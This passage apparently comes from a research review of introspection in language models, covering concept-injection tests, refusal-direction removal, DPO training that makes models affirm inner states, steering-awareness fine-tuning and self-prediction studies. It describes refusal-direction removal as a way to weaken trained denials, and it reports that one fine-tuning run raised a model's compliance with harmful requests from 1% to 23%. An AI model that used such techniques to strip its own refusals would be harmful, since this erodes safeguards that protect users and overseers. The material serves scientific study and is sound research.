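The model still detects injected thoughts when it writes as the user or without any role, so what it learned is not confined to the assistant. But in some formats it reports injected thoughts when there are none. A missing detector can't explain the false claims it makes as Bob, because it has the same parameters as when it writes as the assistant. More likely, the model claims to notice a thought because that makes a story about an AI with injected thoughts more interesting. The base version's false positives may have the same cause.

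Even in the standard format, the false-positive rate of zero does not hold for every trial number. Each test question begins with a trial number. The researchers used numbers from 1 to 10 and found that some numbers outside this range led the model to make false claims. "Trial 30", for example, reliably led it to report a thought about apples.

### A new ability or a new way of answering

The ICLR 2026 conference abstract of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* described introspection as "largely elicited by post-training rather than pretraining". The full paper later makes the stronger claim that post-training develops the gating mechanism "rather than merely eliciting a pre-existing one", and its abstract calls the circuit absent in base models. However, two of the three gates showed a faint version of the pattern in the base model, so the measurements support a slightly weaker claim.

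Many parts of the circuit probably come from pretraining. A feature for geological terms, for example, helps predict text about rocks. The gates also have ordinary uses, since the texts that activate them most include phrases such as "say no" and "look no further". Post-training seems to add a strong "no" as the default answer to the injection question, together with connections that let an injection weaken it. This ability would be new in that the chat version can do something the base version can't, but it would be built largely from existing parts and closely tied to how the model answers questions.

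This also leaves open how specific the circuit is. If the gates support "no" in general, an injection might suppress them even when the correct answer to an unrelated question is "no". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports this problem in small models. The paper tested models with an injected concept by asking either about an injected thought or about plain facts, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. The injection raised the score for "yes" on both kinds of question, and this general increase explained all of the increase on the question about injections.

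A uniform push towards "yes" explains the larger models' results less well, because it should also have made Gemma's base version answer "yes" more often with an injection than without one, which it did not. But a push that works mainly against a confident "no" would affect the chat version and barely affect the base version. Measuring Gemma's gates while it answers factual questions under injection would help to distinguish an injection detector from a default "no" that is easy to disturb.

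The circuit in Gemma is also compatible with Singh and colleagues' argument that a model can pass the test by being generally sensitive to irregularities. Carriers that respond to granite or to interjections register that something is present, but the two steps do not require the model to represent the irregularity as being in its own activations.

Singh and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning a model on an introspection task may teach it a mechanism specific to that task, in which case its success would reveal little about its general capacities. This objection is weaker for the OLMo experiments, because the preference pairs did not train the model on the injection test. They still caused a change general enough to affect its answers on that test.

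### What changes inside Claude

Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the word directions described earlier to compare a post-trained Claude model with its base model. The researchers define a model's J-space as the part of its activity that a few of these directions can express. They found that the model uses its J-space to report concepts and to reason in several steps.

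The base model already had a J-space, the representations that Claude uses to report what it is thinking about, but post-training changed its contents. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the base model's J-space mostly tracks what is useful for predicting the next words, while the post-trained model's J-space also contains Claude's reactions.

For example, the researchers gave both models a message in which a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and said the pain was gone. While the post-trained model was still reading this message, its J-space contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". At the same point, the base model's J-space contained "pain", "now" and "feels". In similar tests, both models gave similar replies, but the base model tended to represent its reaction only after it had started to reply.

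This difference in timing could matter for injection tests. Lederman and Mahowald found that whether Qwen said "yes" depended mainly on what happened while it processed the prompt, and Gemma's gates are already active on the last token before the reply. A base model that does not prepare an assistant's answer while processing the question may have less opportunity to use evidence of an injection, but nobody appears to have tested this.

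Another experiment comes closer to self-monitoring. The researchers told both the base and post-trained models to copy a sentence without thinking about a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both models copied the sentence perfectly, but the concept still became active in almost every trial. In the post-trained model, words beginning with "fail" also became active in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Neither became active when the researchers told the models to think about the concept.

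The two models failed in the same way, but the post-trained model was much more likely to represent something like a reaction to the failure. The researchers tentatively interpret this as a trace of metacognition. They acknowledge that the instruction might have activated the words that suggest a reaction, whether or not the model failed to follow it. The experiment also tests a different ability from detecting an injection. The researchers ran injection tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did not report the same tests on its base model.

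## What happens when trained denials are weakened

If post-training has taught a model both to detect injections and to deny having thoughts, weakening the denial should make the model report more of the injections it detects. Researchers have tried this by altering a model's activations, by training it further and by changing the prompt, and each method raised the detection rate in at least some models. But a lower threshold for reporting injections could also raise the detection rate, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

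### Removing the refusal direction

Refusal-direction removal cancels the part of a model's activations most associated with refusing requests. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* applies it to the chat version of Gemma 3 27B because the researchers suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse. The table compares the chat model with and without this removal at strength 2.

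| Measure | Original | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| False-positive rate | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| Detection with identification | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Net score, counting any detection | +10.8 | +56.5 |
| Net score, counting only correct names | +4.6 | +16.8 |

The net score rises a lot by either definition. When the altered version reports a thought, it names the right concept 38% of the time, compared with 43% for the original. This is weak evidence that the additional detections are almost as well founded as the old ones, because at strength 4 the original names the right concept on more than half of trials even when the researchers write the "yes" for it.

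The choice of strength also makes the gain look bigger. The comparison uses strength 2 because stronger injections made the altered version incoherent, but the original does much better at strength 4, with a net score of +38.2. Compared with that score, removing the refusal direction adds about 18 points instead of 46.

The researchers found that the direction separating the concepts Gemma usually detects from those it usually misses is almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.09 (0 is exactly perpendicular). This suggests that the concepts the original model detects are not mainly those whose injection cancels part of the refusal direction.

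When the experiment was repeated on Ministral-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, the net score rose in all four. At the best combination of layer and strength, the improvement ranged from 14.6 points in OLMo to 58.2 in Gemma, which was retested by the same method. Removing a random direction of the same size did not raise the score in most settings, so the gain does not come from disturbing the network in general.

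These figures are rougher than the main result for Gemma. The researchers estimated detection from the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" instead of grading full replies, and they ran only ten control trials per setting. A model that raises no false alarms in ten trials could still have a false-positive rate of up to 26%. Picking the best setting also inflates the gains. The gain averaged over layers at strength 2 was 32.9 points in Gemma and negligible in OLMo.

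OLMo's small gain fits the earlier finding that DPO on safety examples alone improved its score less than DPO on any other kind of data. If refusals had little to do with how OLMo learned to answer the injection question, removing them should not change its answers much.

### Did Gemma's sensitivity change, or only its threshold?

The altered version of Gemma has a sensitivity of

d′ = z(63.8%) − z(7.3%) = 0.35 + 1.45 ≈ 1.8.

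The formula gives no value for the original, which had no false positives, but we can work out what false-positive rate, F, would give it the same d′. (This calculation and those that follow are not the researchers' own.) Its detection rate is 10.8%, so

z(F) = z(10.8%) − 1.81 = −1.24 − 1.81 ≈ −3.04, and F ≈ 0.12%.

A single detector with a d′ of 1.8 would therefore produce both versions' results if removing the refusal direction only lowered its reporting threshold:

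| Threshold (standard deviations above the control average) | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.04 | 10.8% | 0.12% |
| 2.5 | 24% | 0.6% |
| 2.0 | 42% | 2.3% |
| 1.45 | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The observed false positive rate of 0% is hard to distinguish from 0.12%. If the true rate were 0.12%, the researchers would need about 2,600 control trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one false positive. They describe 100 injection trials per concept, ten for each trial number from 1 to 10. If they ran the control trials the same way, there would be 100 of them, and zero false positives in 100 trials is compatible with any true rate up to about 3%.

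Adding more control trials would help less than it seems, because they differ only in the trial number at the start of the question. Thousands of trials would mostly repeat the same ten prompts, and Gemma makes false claims at some trial numbers outside those ten.

No number of trials without a false positive could show that removing the refusal direction made Gemma a better detector, either. If the original model's false-positive rate were below 0.12%, its d′ would be above 1.8, and the removal would have made detection slightly worse. Sensitivity could have improved only if the original model's false-positive rate were above 0.12%, and the researchers observed no false positives from it.

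A single d′ is also a crude measure because detection varies widely by concept. At strength 4, the original model tends to detect vivid things such as thunderstorms and scorpions, but it never detects irony, karma, pillows or silk.

Variation in d′ between concepts makes a lower threshold even harder to rule out. Suppose d′ averages about 2 across concepts, with a standard deviation of 1, which is compatible with the altered version's two rates. If the original has the same detector and a stricter threshold, its false-positive rate would be only 0.01%, and excluding that rate would take about 28,000 control trials without a false positive.

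There is some sign that removing the refusal direction changes more than Gemma's threshold for answering "yes". In the altered version, the gates that push the answer towards "no" behave as before, but the activity of some evidence carriers is less closely related to detection. The researchers suggest that the removal may let the model use other evidence. However, this finding is a correlation, and it doesn't show that the model's answers became more sensitive overall.

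The altered version said "yes" on 63.8% of trials. The loss of certainty described in *Introspection or entropy?* can't fully explain this, because it can't raise the probability of "yes" above 50%.

The researchers could test whether removing the refusal direction changed only the threshold for answering "yes", without running thousands of control trials. For each trial, they could subtract the original model's score for "no" from its score for "yes", and count the answer as "yes" whenever the difference exceeds a lower cut-off, chosen so that 7.3% of control trials pass. If about 63.8% of injection trials also passed, only the threshold would have changed. Until someone does this, a lower threshold is the simplest explanation of Gemma's result, and the published rates can be explained without any gain in sensitivity.

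### Training models to affirm inner states

Removing the refusal direction is an indirect way to weaken denials of inner states, because the direction concerns refusals in general. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also tests a more direct method. The researchers took the finished chat versions of the same five models and gave them extra DPO training on about 1,000 pairs of responses. They made five sets of pairs to find out which aspect of the training matters.

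| Set of pairs | Preferred response | Rejected response | Result at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner states | Says in the first person that it has emotions or experiences | Denies this "as an LLM" | Better in four of five models, with few false positives |
| Functional counterpart | Says that something in it plays the same role as a human feeling | Stresses that an AI is unlike a human | Better in all five models, with few false positives |
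| Emotive voice | Expresses surprise, awe or delight | Gives a competent, flat answer | More detections, but many more false positives |
| Hedging | Is tentative | Is firm, whether it affirms or denies | No effect |
| Random | Comes from the Allen Institute's general DPO data | Comes from the same data | Less consistent gains than the first two sets |

The emotive set is a useful control because Gemma sounds excited when it detects something. For example, its report of an injected thought about chocolate began, "Oh... oh wow. Okay. Yes." Training that merely encouraged this style raised the detection rate, but it also raised false positives, which the two affirming sets did not. Training on hedging had no effect, so making a model less firm in general is not enough either.

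The researchers conclude that denials learned during refusal training suppress true detection. The results partly support this. What a model has learned to say about its inner states does affect how often it reports an injection, even though the training pairs are about topics such as emotions and experience.

But a lower threshold can still produce few false positives. In the table above, lowering the threshold from 3.04 to 2.0 raises detection from 11% to 42%, but false positives only from 0.12% to 2.3%. The emotive set could have lowered the same threshold much further. If the threshold dropped so low that the model said "yes" on 80% of control trials, then with a d′ of 1.8 it would also say "yes" on nearly all injection trials, and its net score would be only about 20. One detector with different thresholds could therefore produce both patterns.

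As with refusal-direction removal, Gemma gained the most from the affirming sets, together with Qwen2.5-14B, and OLMo gained the least. SFT on the same data did not reproduce the effect and often led the models to claim injected thoughts indiscriminately. Similarly, when the researchers retrained OLMo's earlier checkpoints, SFT on good examples failed but DPO succeeded.

Ferrara tried to uncover hidden reports of pain in Qwen2.5-7B and got a different result. The model still didn't name the pain after an add-on had removed its tendency to deny feelings. The two results are compatible because Ferrara's model had to name a particular state, whereas these models only had to detect that something was there. Gemma and other models can often detect a state without naming it. The affirming pairs also resemble the data that other researchers have used to train models to claim consciousness, so they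 may change more than the model's answers about injections.

### Signs of a "yes" in a model that answers "no"

Both of these methods alter the model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues left Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as it was and looked for evidence of an injection that its answers did not reveal. As a model reads, it stores vectors for each token at each layer, and it consults these when it processes later tokens. The experiment relies on this store:

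1. The researchers inject a concept into layers 21 to 42 while the model reads an opening message and a fixed reply, which consists of a pair of brackets.
2. They stop the injection. The text is the same as on a control trial, and only the stored vectors differ.
3. They add a second message asking whether the model detects an injected thought, and begin its reply with "The answer is".
4. They read off the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word.

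Reading the probabilities reveals changes that would be almost invisible in sampled answers. The logit lens extends this to earlier layers by applying the model's final readout step to the vector h that leaves layer ℓ:

probabilities at layer ℓ = softmax(W h).

The matrix W gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a vector from partway through the network is often an unfinished version of the final one, and W works on it to some extent. Vectors from earlier layers don't match the vocabulary perfectly, so the researchers added up the probabilities of several forms of "yes", including the Chinese one.

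With an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 and then dropped sharply. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (Vogel, 2025), a blog post by the later paper's first author, describes an earlier version of the experiment in which "yes" rose twice among the later layers. The first rise appeared only with a strong injection and a long prompt, while the second appeared in every condition and, to a lesser extent, on control trials. The evidence of detection is therefore the gap between injection and control trials, not the high probability itself.

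Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the late drop. Post-training may penalise claims of unusual abilities. Pretraining may make such claims unlikely, since few texts describe an AI that can detect injections. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to a cautious "no". They tested none of these, and only the first would make the drop a trained denial.

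### Is the hidden signal about the injection?

As a control, the researchers replaced each concept vector with a random one of the same length. This raised the average probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 points for the real concept vectors. The difference is good evidence that the effect depends on a meaningful direction, although a random vector of equal length may also disturb the network less.

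Injections changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 points on ordinary questions with an obvious answer, but by as much as 25.8 points on ordinary questions that the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest change on the injection question with the same framing was 39.1 points, but in several conditions the change was larger on the questions the model tends to get wrong. Some of the signal probably reflects the model's uncertainty, as *Introspection or entropy?* would predict.

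Vogel's earlier post drew a misleading conclusion because its comparison questions had obvious answers. It reported that the model could also detect when its stored vectors came from a different version of itself, one fine-tuned on insecure code, which tends to make a model misbehave more widely. The swap raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 6.0% but barely changed it on questions whose answer was plainly no. The later paper repeated the test with questions that have no clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The swap raised "yes" by 11.9 points on those questions and by only 0.8 points on questions about the intervention, so the paper no longer counts the result as detection.

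The researchers also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected. It had to answer with a number from a list that they shuffled each time, so a tendency to say "bread" would not help. They measured success by mutual information, which is how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the injected concept. This is zero for guessing and log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, for perfect answers. At layer 62, it was 0.61 bits with a plain version of the question and 1.05 bits with a document about AI introspection.

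At that layer, the model picked "programming" on 99.7% of the trials in which it was the right answer, and "truth" on 95.6%. But it picked one of these two on about three quarters of all trials and almost never picked "cats" or "bread". Some information about the concept clearly survives, as the researchers claim. They also accept that the injected representation may persist until the model is asked the question, without any process in the model that monitors its own states. The mutual information was highest (1.66 bits) with a prompt for which detection was no better than chance.

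### What the added text does

Qwen-32B's average probability of answering "yes" on injection trials reached 39.9% with the document about AI introspection. This document states that models can introspect, explains how they might do so through stored vectors, and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper.

The document might work by countering a trained denial or because it is long. The researchers inject the concept into every token of the opening message, so a longer message gives the model more altered vectors to attend to. Vogel tested this with nonsense text of the same length and with a version of the prompt that gave the wrong location for the injection. The table shows the results for the concept "cat". The last column, calculated from Vogel's figures, is the change in the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no".

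| Added text | "Yes" without an injection | "Yes" with an injection | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | 0.52% | 1.3 |
| Document | 0.76% | 53.1% | 5.0 |
| Document, with the wrong location | 3.3% | 22.3% | 2.1 |
| Filler of the same length | 0.02% | 4.2% | 5.4 |

Vogel concludes that length is not the only cause, because the document produced far more "yes" answers than the filler. But the injection moved the gap slightly further with the filler than with the document. The document's main additional effect was to raise the starting point from 0.02% to 0.76%. On this measure, the length of the text made the model more sensitive to the injection, and the document's content made it more likely to say "yes" in general. The d′ formula attributes slightly more of the effect to the content, with a value of 1.8 for the filler and 2.5 for the document.

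A general push towards "yes" accounts for only part of this. With the same document, the "cat" injection raised the probability of "yes" on obvious factual questions from about 0.001% to 0.005%. This changed the gap by roughly 1.6, about a third of the change on the injection question.

These figures are for one of the nine concepts Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used. They combined four ways of describing the intervention with six choices of document: no document, the one about AI introspection, and four others of similar length, which were filler, a poetic text about attention, a cheerful text about gardening, and a history of introspection in human psychology. They scored each combination by accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers on injection trials and the share on control trials.

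When the prompt correctly said that the researchers might inject a concept into the model's activations, accuracy was 50.1% with no document and 70% with a document about AI introspection. No other document raised it above 57%. The researchers fairly infer that neither a positive tone nor the topic of introspection explains the effect, but accuracy depends on the threshold. With Vogel's figures for "cat", the filler would score 52% and the document about AI introspection 76%, although the injection moved the gap about equally in both.

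The document was unnecessary when the researchers asked a vaguer question, whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". Accuracy was 68% without a document. Every document raised it further, and the nonsense filler raised it most, to 84%. The researchers suggest that mentioning injected thoughts may trigger a learned denial, which the vague question avoids. The vague question may also be easier because an injected concept really is more prominent in the network, so a model could answer correctly without detecting that anyone had tampered with it.

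Falsely telling the model that the researchers had changed its weights through fine-tuning worked about as well as telling it the truth. Accuracy was 84% with the document about AI introspection. The document therefore does not bring out knowledge of what kind of change took place.

The results for larger models differ again. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy rose from 55% with no document to between 79% and 94% with any one of the five, so it hardly mattered which document it was given. Its highest accuracy, 96.6%, came from combining the false story about fine-tuning with the poetic text.

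The document about AI introspection almost completely removed Llama-3.3-70B's tendency to deny having an injected thought. Its accuracy fell below chance, to 37.9%, largely because its false-positive rate rose to 97%. These two figures imply that it said "yes" on about 73% of injection trials, so an injection made a "yes" less likely.

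## Training a model directly to report injections

Removing refusals or training a model to affirm inner states changes its answers to the injection question without showing it any injections. Other researchers have trained models on the injection test itself, supplying the right answer on every training trial. Lindsey suggested that a light round of such training might make comparisons between models fairer by removing differences that come from "post-training quirks rather than genuine introspective capability".

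Suppose a production model and its helpful-only variant have equally good injection detectors, but one answers "yes" too rarely and the other too often. Training both on correct answers should give them the same reporting threshold, so their scores should converge. If one has a worse detector, a gap should remain. This reasoning holds only if the training is too weak to build a new detector. Stronger training could give both models the same new detector, and their scores would then converge even if one had started with a worse detector.

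### One added vector

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used the lightest training so far. It left all the parameters of Gemma 3 27B's chat version fixed and trained a single vector of a few thousand numbers, which it added to the output of one layer on every trial. It used 400 concepts, with ten injection trials and ten control trials for each. The target reply was "Yes, I detect an injected thought about the word", followed by the concept, on injection trials and a plain denial on control trials.

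They then tested the vector on 100 other concepts. It worked best at layer 29, where it raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of detection with identification by 54.7 points, with no false positives. The model must therefore have detected at most 25.3% of these injections without the vector. In earlier experiments, the model had detected about 39% at its best setting, so part of the gain reflects a low starting point.

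The added vector is the same on every trial, so it can't carry information about whether there is an injection or which concept it contains. The ability to tell the trials apart must come from the original network. This makes the result better evidence of an existing ability than a similar result from training that changes the network's parameters.

The researchers conclude that the vector mainly makes the model report injections more assertively and does not create a new mechanism. They give several reasons:

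- The vector improved detection even when the injection came at a later layer than the vector, and it did not fundamentally change which injection layers worked best. This suggests that it amplifies components that were already there.
- The logit lens shows that the vector contains a general push towards "yes", which may counteract the gates that push the answer towards "no".
- The vector made replies to questions about introspection much shorter but barely changed replies to greetings or reasoning problems.

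Their analysis of the circuit fits this conclusion less well. With the vector, the most important gate contributed less to detection, and some features in the last few layers began to contribute. The model may therefore use its existing parts in a partly new way.

A lower reporting threshold could explain much of the rise in detection. The false-positive rate was zero both before and after training, so we can't tell from it how much sensitivity changed. A lower threshold can't explain why forced identification improved by 21.9 points, since in that test the researchers write the "yes" themselves. But the model may have improved there because it learned what kind of answer to give, since every positive training example named a single word.

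Lindsey also asked how well this kind of training would generalise to other introspective abilities. The researchers tested the same model, with and without the vector, on other tasks that involve self-knowledge.

| Measure | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled replies that the model recognises as not its own | 36.3% | 16.1% |
| Its own replies that it wrongly disowns | 5.6% | 3.1% |
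| Reasoning that admits the influence of a hint, general-knowledge questions | 37.5% | 21.5% |
| Reasoning that admits the influence of a hint, advanced science questions | 44.6% | 19.4% |

The first two rows give a d′ of about 1.2 without the vector and 0.9 with it, so the vector made Gemma somewhat worse at telling its own words from someone else's. It also made Gemma readier to claim words as its own. The researchers suspect that the short, assertive training examples caused this, because the vector also roughly halved the length of the replies. They caution that improving one narrow behaviour is not the same as giving a model broader introspective awareness.

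### Retraining seven models

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) changed the models much more in *Steering Awareness*. The first version, from November 2025, covered a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The 2026 version covers seven chat models and uses LoRA to train additional parameters throughout each network.

The training data contained 6,828 examples about injections, based on 500 concepts. In half of the detection examples, the model had to name the injected concept. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. The rest had a random vector or no injection. The researchers added an equal number of ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve the models' other abilities, and trained the models for four passes over the data.

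They injected each concept only at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the network. The model therefore had to name the concept after the injection had stopped, unlike in Lindsey's test. The table shows results for 121 concepts that were not in the training data.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Identification after training |
|---|---|---|---|
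| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models reported an injection in the main test's 125 trials without one. That is compatible with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 2.4%. In a separate experiment on where to inject the vector, Gemma 2 9B had false-positive rates of 4–6%, including 5% with the injection at the last token. The lack of false positives in the main test may therefore depend on details of the set-up.

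The ability generalised well to new concepts. The 121 test concepts included abstract nouns, verbs, technical notation and words in 13 languages, and Gemma 2 9B detected at least 86% of each group at strength 4. The ability generalised less well to vectors calculated by other methods. Among vectors of the same length, Gemma detected 89–96% of those that pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, but at most 9% of those that pointed in very different directions.

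Fonseca Rivera and Africa infer that the model learned to recognise a particular range of directions rather than anomalies in general. But the training data included random vectors for which the right answer was "no", so they partly taught the model to ignore other directions. The result is therefore weak evidence of what models detect without such training. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, reported some of Lindsey's random vectors.

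The training also had large side effects. Without any injection, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of a sample of 100 harmful requests before training and 23% afterwards. Gemma 2 9B's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Scaling the trained parameters down to 90% preserved detection and recovered some of the lost ability, but the mathematics score rose to only 33.2%.

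Lindsey had lighter training in mind than this. The loss of refusals would be a particular problem for comparing variants, because it would make a production model more like its helpful-only variant, and their scores might converge for that reason alone. The single vector is better suited to the comparison because it barely affected refusals. Gemma refused 10.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts without it and 9.4% with it.

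### What success after training shows

Success on new concepts shows that the network contains information about the injection and that training can connect it to a verbal report, but not that the model used that information before training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa give a mathematical argument for why detection should be learnable. The same argument explains why success after training is weak evidence of earlier introspection.

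Suppose that without an injection, the activations at some layer vary around an average μ, with a covariance matrix Σ that describes how much they vary in each direction. An injection adds αv, so the activations become H′ = H + αv. If the variation is normally distributed, the best possible detector for a known v calculates

s = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (H′ − μ)

and reports an injection when s is large enough. The score measures how far the activations have moved in the direction of v, giving less weight to directions in which they vary a lot anyway. Its average is 0 without an injection and α vᵀΣ⁻¹v with one, and its standard deviation is √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) in both cases. Dividing the difference between the averages by the standard deviation gives

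d′ = α √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

A simple weighted sum of the activations can therefore detect any injection that is strong enough, whether or not the model has ever monitored its own states. Fine-tuning only has to teach the model to approximate this sum and to answer "yes" when the result indicates an injection, which makes the fine-tuned model similar in that respect to a probe with verbal output.

The formula also implies that doubling the strength doubles d′. The researchers found that Gemma 2 9B detected 0% of injections at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. They take this sharp rise as support for their account, but the rates don't fit the formula closely. The last two imply a d′ of 1.4 at strength 1 and a false-positive rate of about 10%, which would give a detection rate of about 29% at strength 0.5 rather than the observed 0%. The trained model probably does something more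 complicated than the ideal detector.

Measurements inside Gemma 2 9B also suggest that training created a new link to the report. In the trained model, different injections cause changes that gradually turn towards a shared direction in later layers, and that direction leads to a "yes". The untrained model transforms injections in a similarly regular way, but towards a different direction. When the researchers put the change predicted from the untrained model into the trained one, it did not trigger a report. They conclude that training redirected an existing computation. That computation passes an injection on to later layers, as any network would, and was not previously linked to this kind of report.

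*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* provides a clearer case of a model that showed no ability before training. The paper tested whether Llama models could identify which of ten sentences contained an injection. The 1-billion-parameter model was right 9.6% of the time before training on the task, which is about chance, and 60.6% of the time afterward. The paper says that training unlocked a latent capacity, but it may equally have taught the model something new.

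They also report that the improvement carried over to a task the model wasn't trained on, identifying which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The 1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on this task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Chance is 50%, so the average only rose from below chance to about chance. At its best combination of layer and strength, the model reached 100%, compared with 49.9% before training, so there may be some transfer in particular settings.

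Some chat models can use information about an injection in their answers, at least partly, without being trained to report injections. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten tokens and asked three chat models to name the position or answer "none". The models picked the right position on 44–66% of injection trials, compared with 10% for random guessing among the positions. On control trials, they answered "none" 63–89% of the time. The researchers had selected the 300 concepts that each model located best, so the figures are higher than they would be for arbitrary concepts.

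Zou and colleagues also found that one group of attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention) influences whether a model reports a position, and a different group influences which position it reports. Suppressing the first group made the models answer "none" more often, even when the second group still carried the position. A model can therefore have usable information that it does not report, and in that case light training might help without building a new detector.

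### Has anyone tested Lindsey's suggestion?

No published study appears to have given the same short training to several post-training variants of one base model and then compared them on the injection test. Results for different models don't suggest that training generally makes their scores more alike. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found detection rates of 0% to 8.1% before training and 43.3% to 95.5% afterwards. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, the 8-billion-parameter Llama did best before training and worst after it, with an average accuracy of 28.3%, compared with 60.6% for the smallest model. A model's score after training partly measures how well the training method works on that model.

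These comparisons don't refute Lindsey, because the models also differ in size or pretraining, and he expected training to remove only the differences that come from post-training quirks. The comparison closest to a test of this is between Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ 32B. Both come from Alibaba and have 64 layers, and they probably share a base model, though Fonseca Rivera and Africa don't say so. Training raised Qwen 2.5's detection rate from 7.9% to 95.5% and QwQ's from 5.8% to 94.8%, and their identification rates after training were also almost equal. Lindsey's suggestion predicts similar rates after training, but the two detection rates were already so close that there was hardly any difference to remove.

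In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a related method that trains across variants of a model. They fine-tuned one chat model into hundreds of versions with different known behaviours. They then trained one set of additional parameters to make all these versions describe their behaviours, and applied it to versions not used in that training. But the versions report their learned behaviours, not whether someone has altered their activations. They also all start from a model that has already been through post-training.

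Researchers could use the public checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B to test properly whether DPO changes the detector itself or how the model answers the question. They could train one added vector on each checkpoint, with the same examples, and measure detection and false positives on new concepts after different amounts of training. If the SFT checkpoint matched the DPO checkpoint after a few dozen examples, the difference between them would probably lie in how they answer the question. If it needed thousands of examples or never matched the DPO checkpoint, DPO would more likely have changed the detector. The same experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma would show whether the added vector still works where the gates are weak or absent.

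## Models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour

An older line of work trains models to predict their own behaviour instead of reporting what is happening inside them. This method needs no access to a model's activations, so researchers can also use it on closed models such as GPT-4o. Several earlier studies had asked models to predict their own answers, and *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) added a comparison with a second model trained on the same facts. Later work on self-prediction has mostly built on that comparison or disputed it.

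### A contest between two predictors

Suppose a model, given the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount", continues with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask it to imagine receiving that sentence and to name the second character of its response. The correct answer is "u", and the model has to give it immediately, without writing out "Fuji" first. A model that would have continued with "Everest" should answer "v", so knowledge of mountains is not enough. The researchers ask for a property of the response because a model could reproduce the whole response by ignoring the question and continuing the sentence.

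Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 30,000 such questions from six sets of prompts and tested it on six other sets. The questions covered the same properties in training and testing, such as whether a number would be even or whether a choice would favour wealth. The test therefore shows whether the skill carries over to new prompts, but not to new kinds of question.

In this comparison, model A trains on questions about its own answers, and model B then trains on the same number and mix of questions about A's answers. If A were relying only on patterns in the training examples, B should predict A's answers about as well as A does, especially if B is the more capable model.

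| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own answers more accurately than the other model did, so the result can't come from one of them being the better predictor in general. GPT-4 also had an advantage in predicting itself, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points. More training data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

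Binder and colleagues take A's advantage as evidence of privileged access, meaning that A can obtain information about itself that an outside observer can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the usual human example of hunger, which a person can notice without watching her own behaviour.

Before it was fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour, GPT-4o was right only 32.6% of the time. Models without this fine-tuning did roughly as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even after fine-tuning, GPT-4o did no better than that baseline on some properties, such as the third word of its response.

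The trained models also predicted how often they would give each answer. If a model says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% when asked for an animal, it should predict a 70% chance that the second character of its answer is "a". The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer. For one set of prompts, training still reduced the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7. GPT-4o, trained on the same answers, had an error of 21.3.

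### When the behaviour changes

To test whether a model might have memorised a description of itself during training, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This second round of training included no questions about GPT-4o's hypothetical behaviour. It changed many of GPT-4o's own answers, including answers to prompts outside the new training data.

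On prompts where GPT-4o's answer had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they had partly followed the change. Results were similar for GPT-4 and weaker for GPT-3.5.

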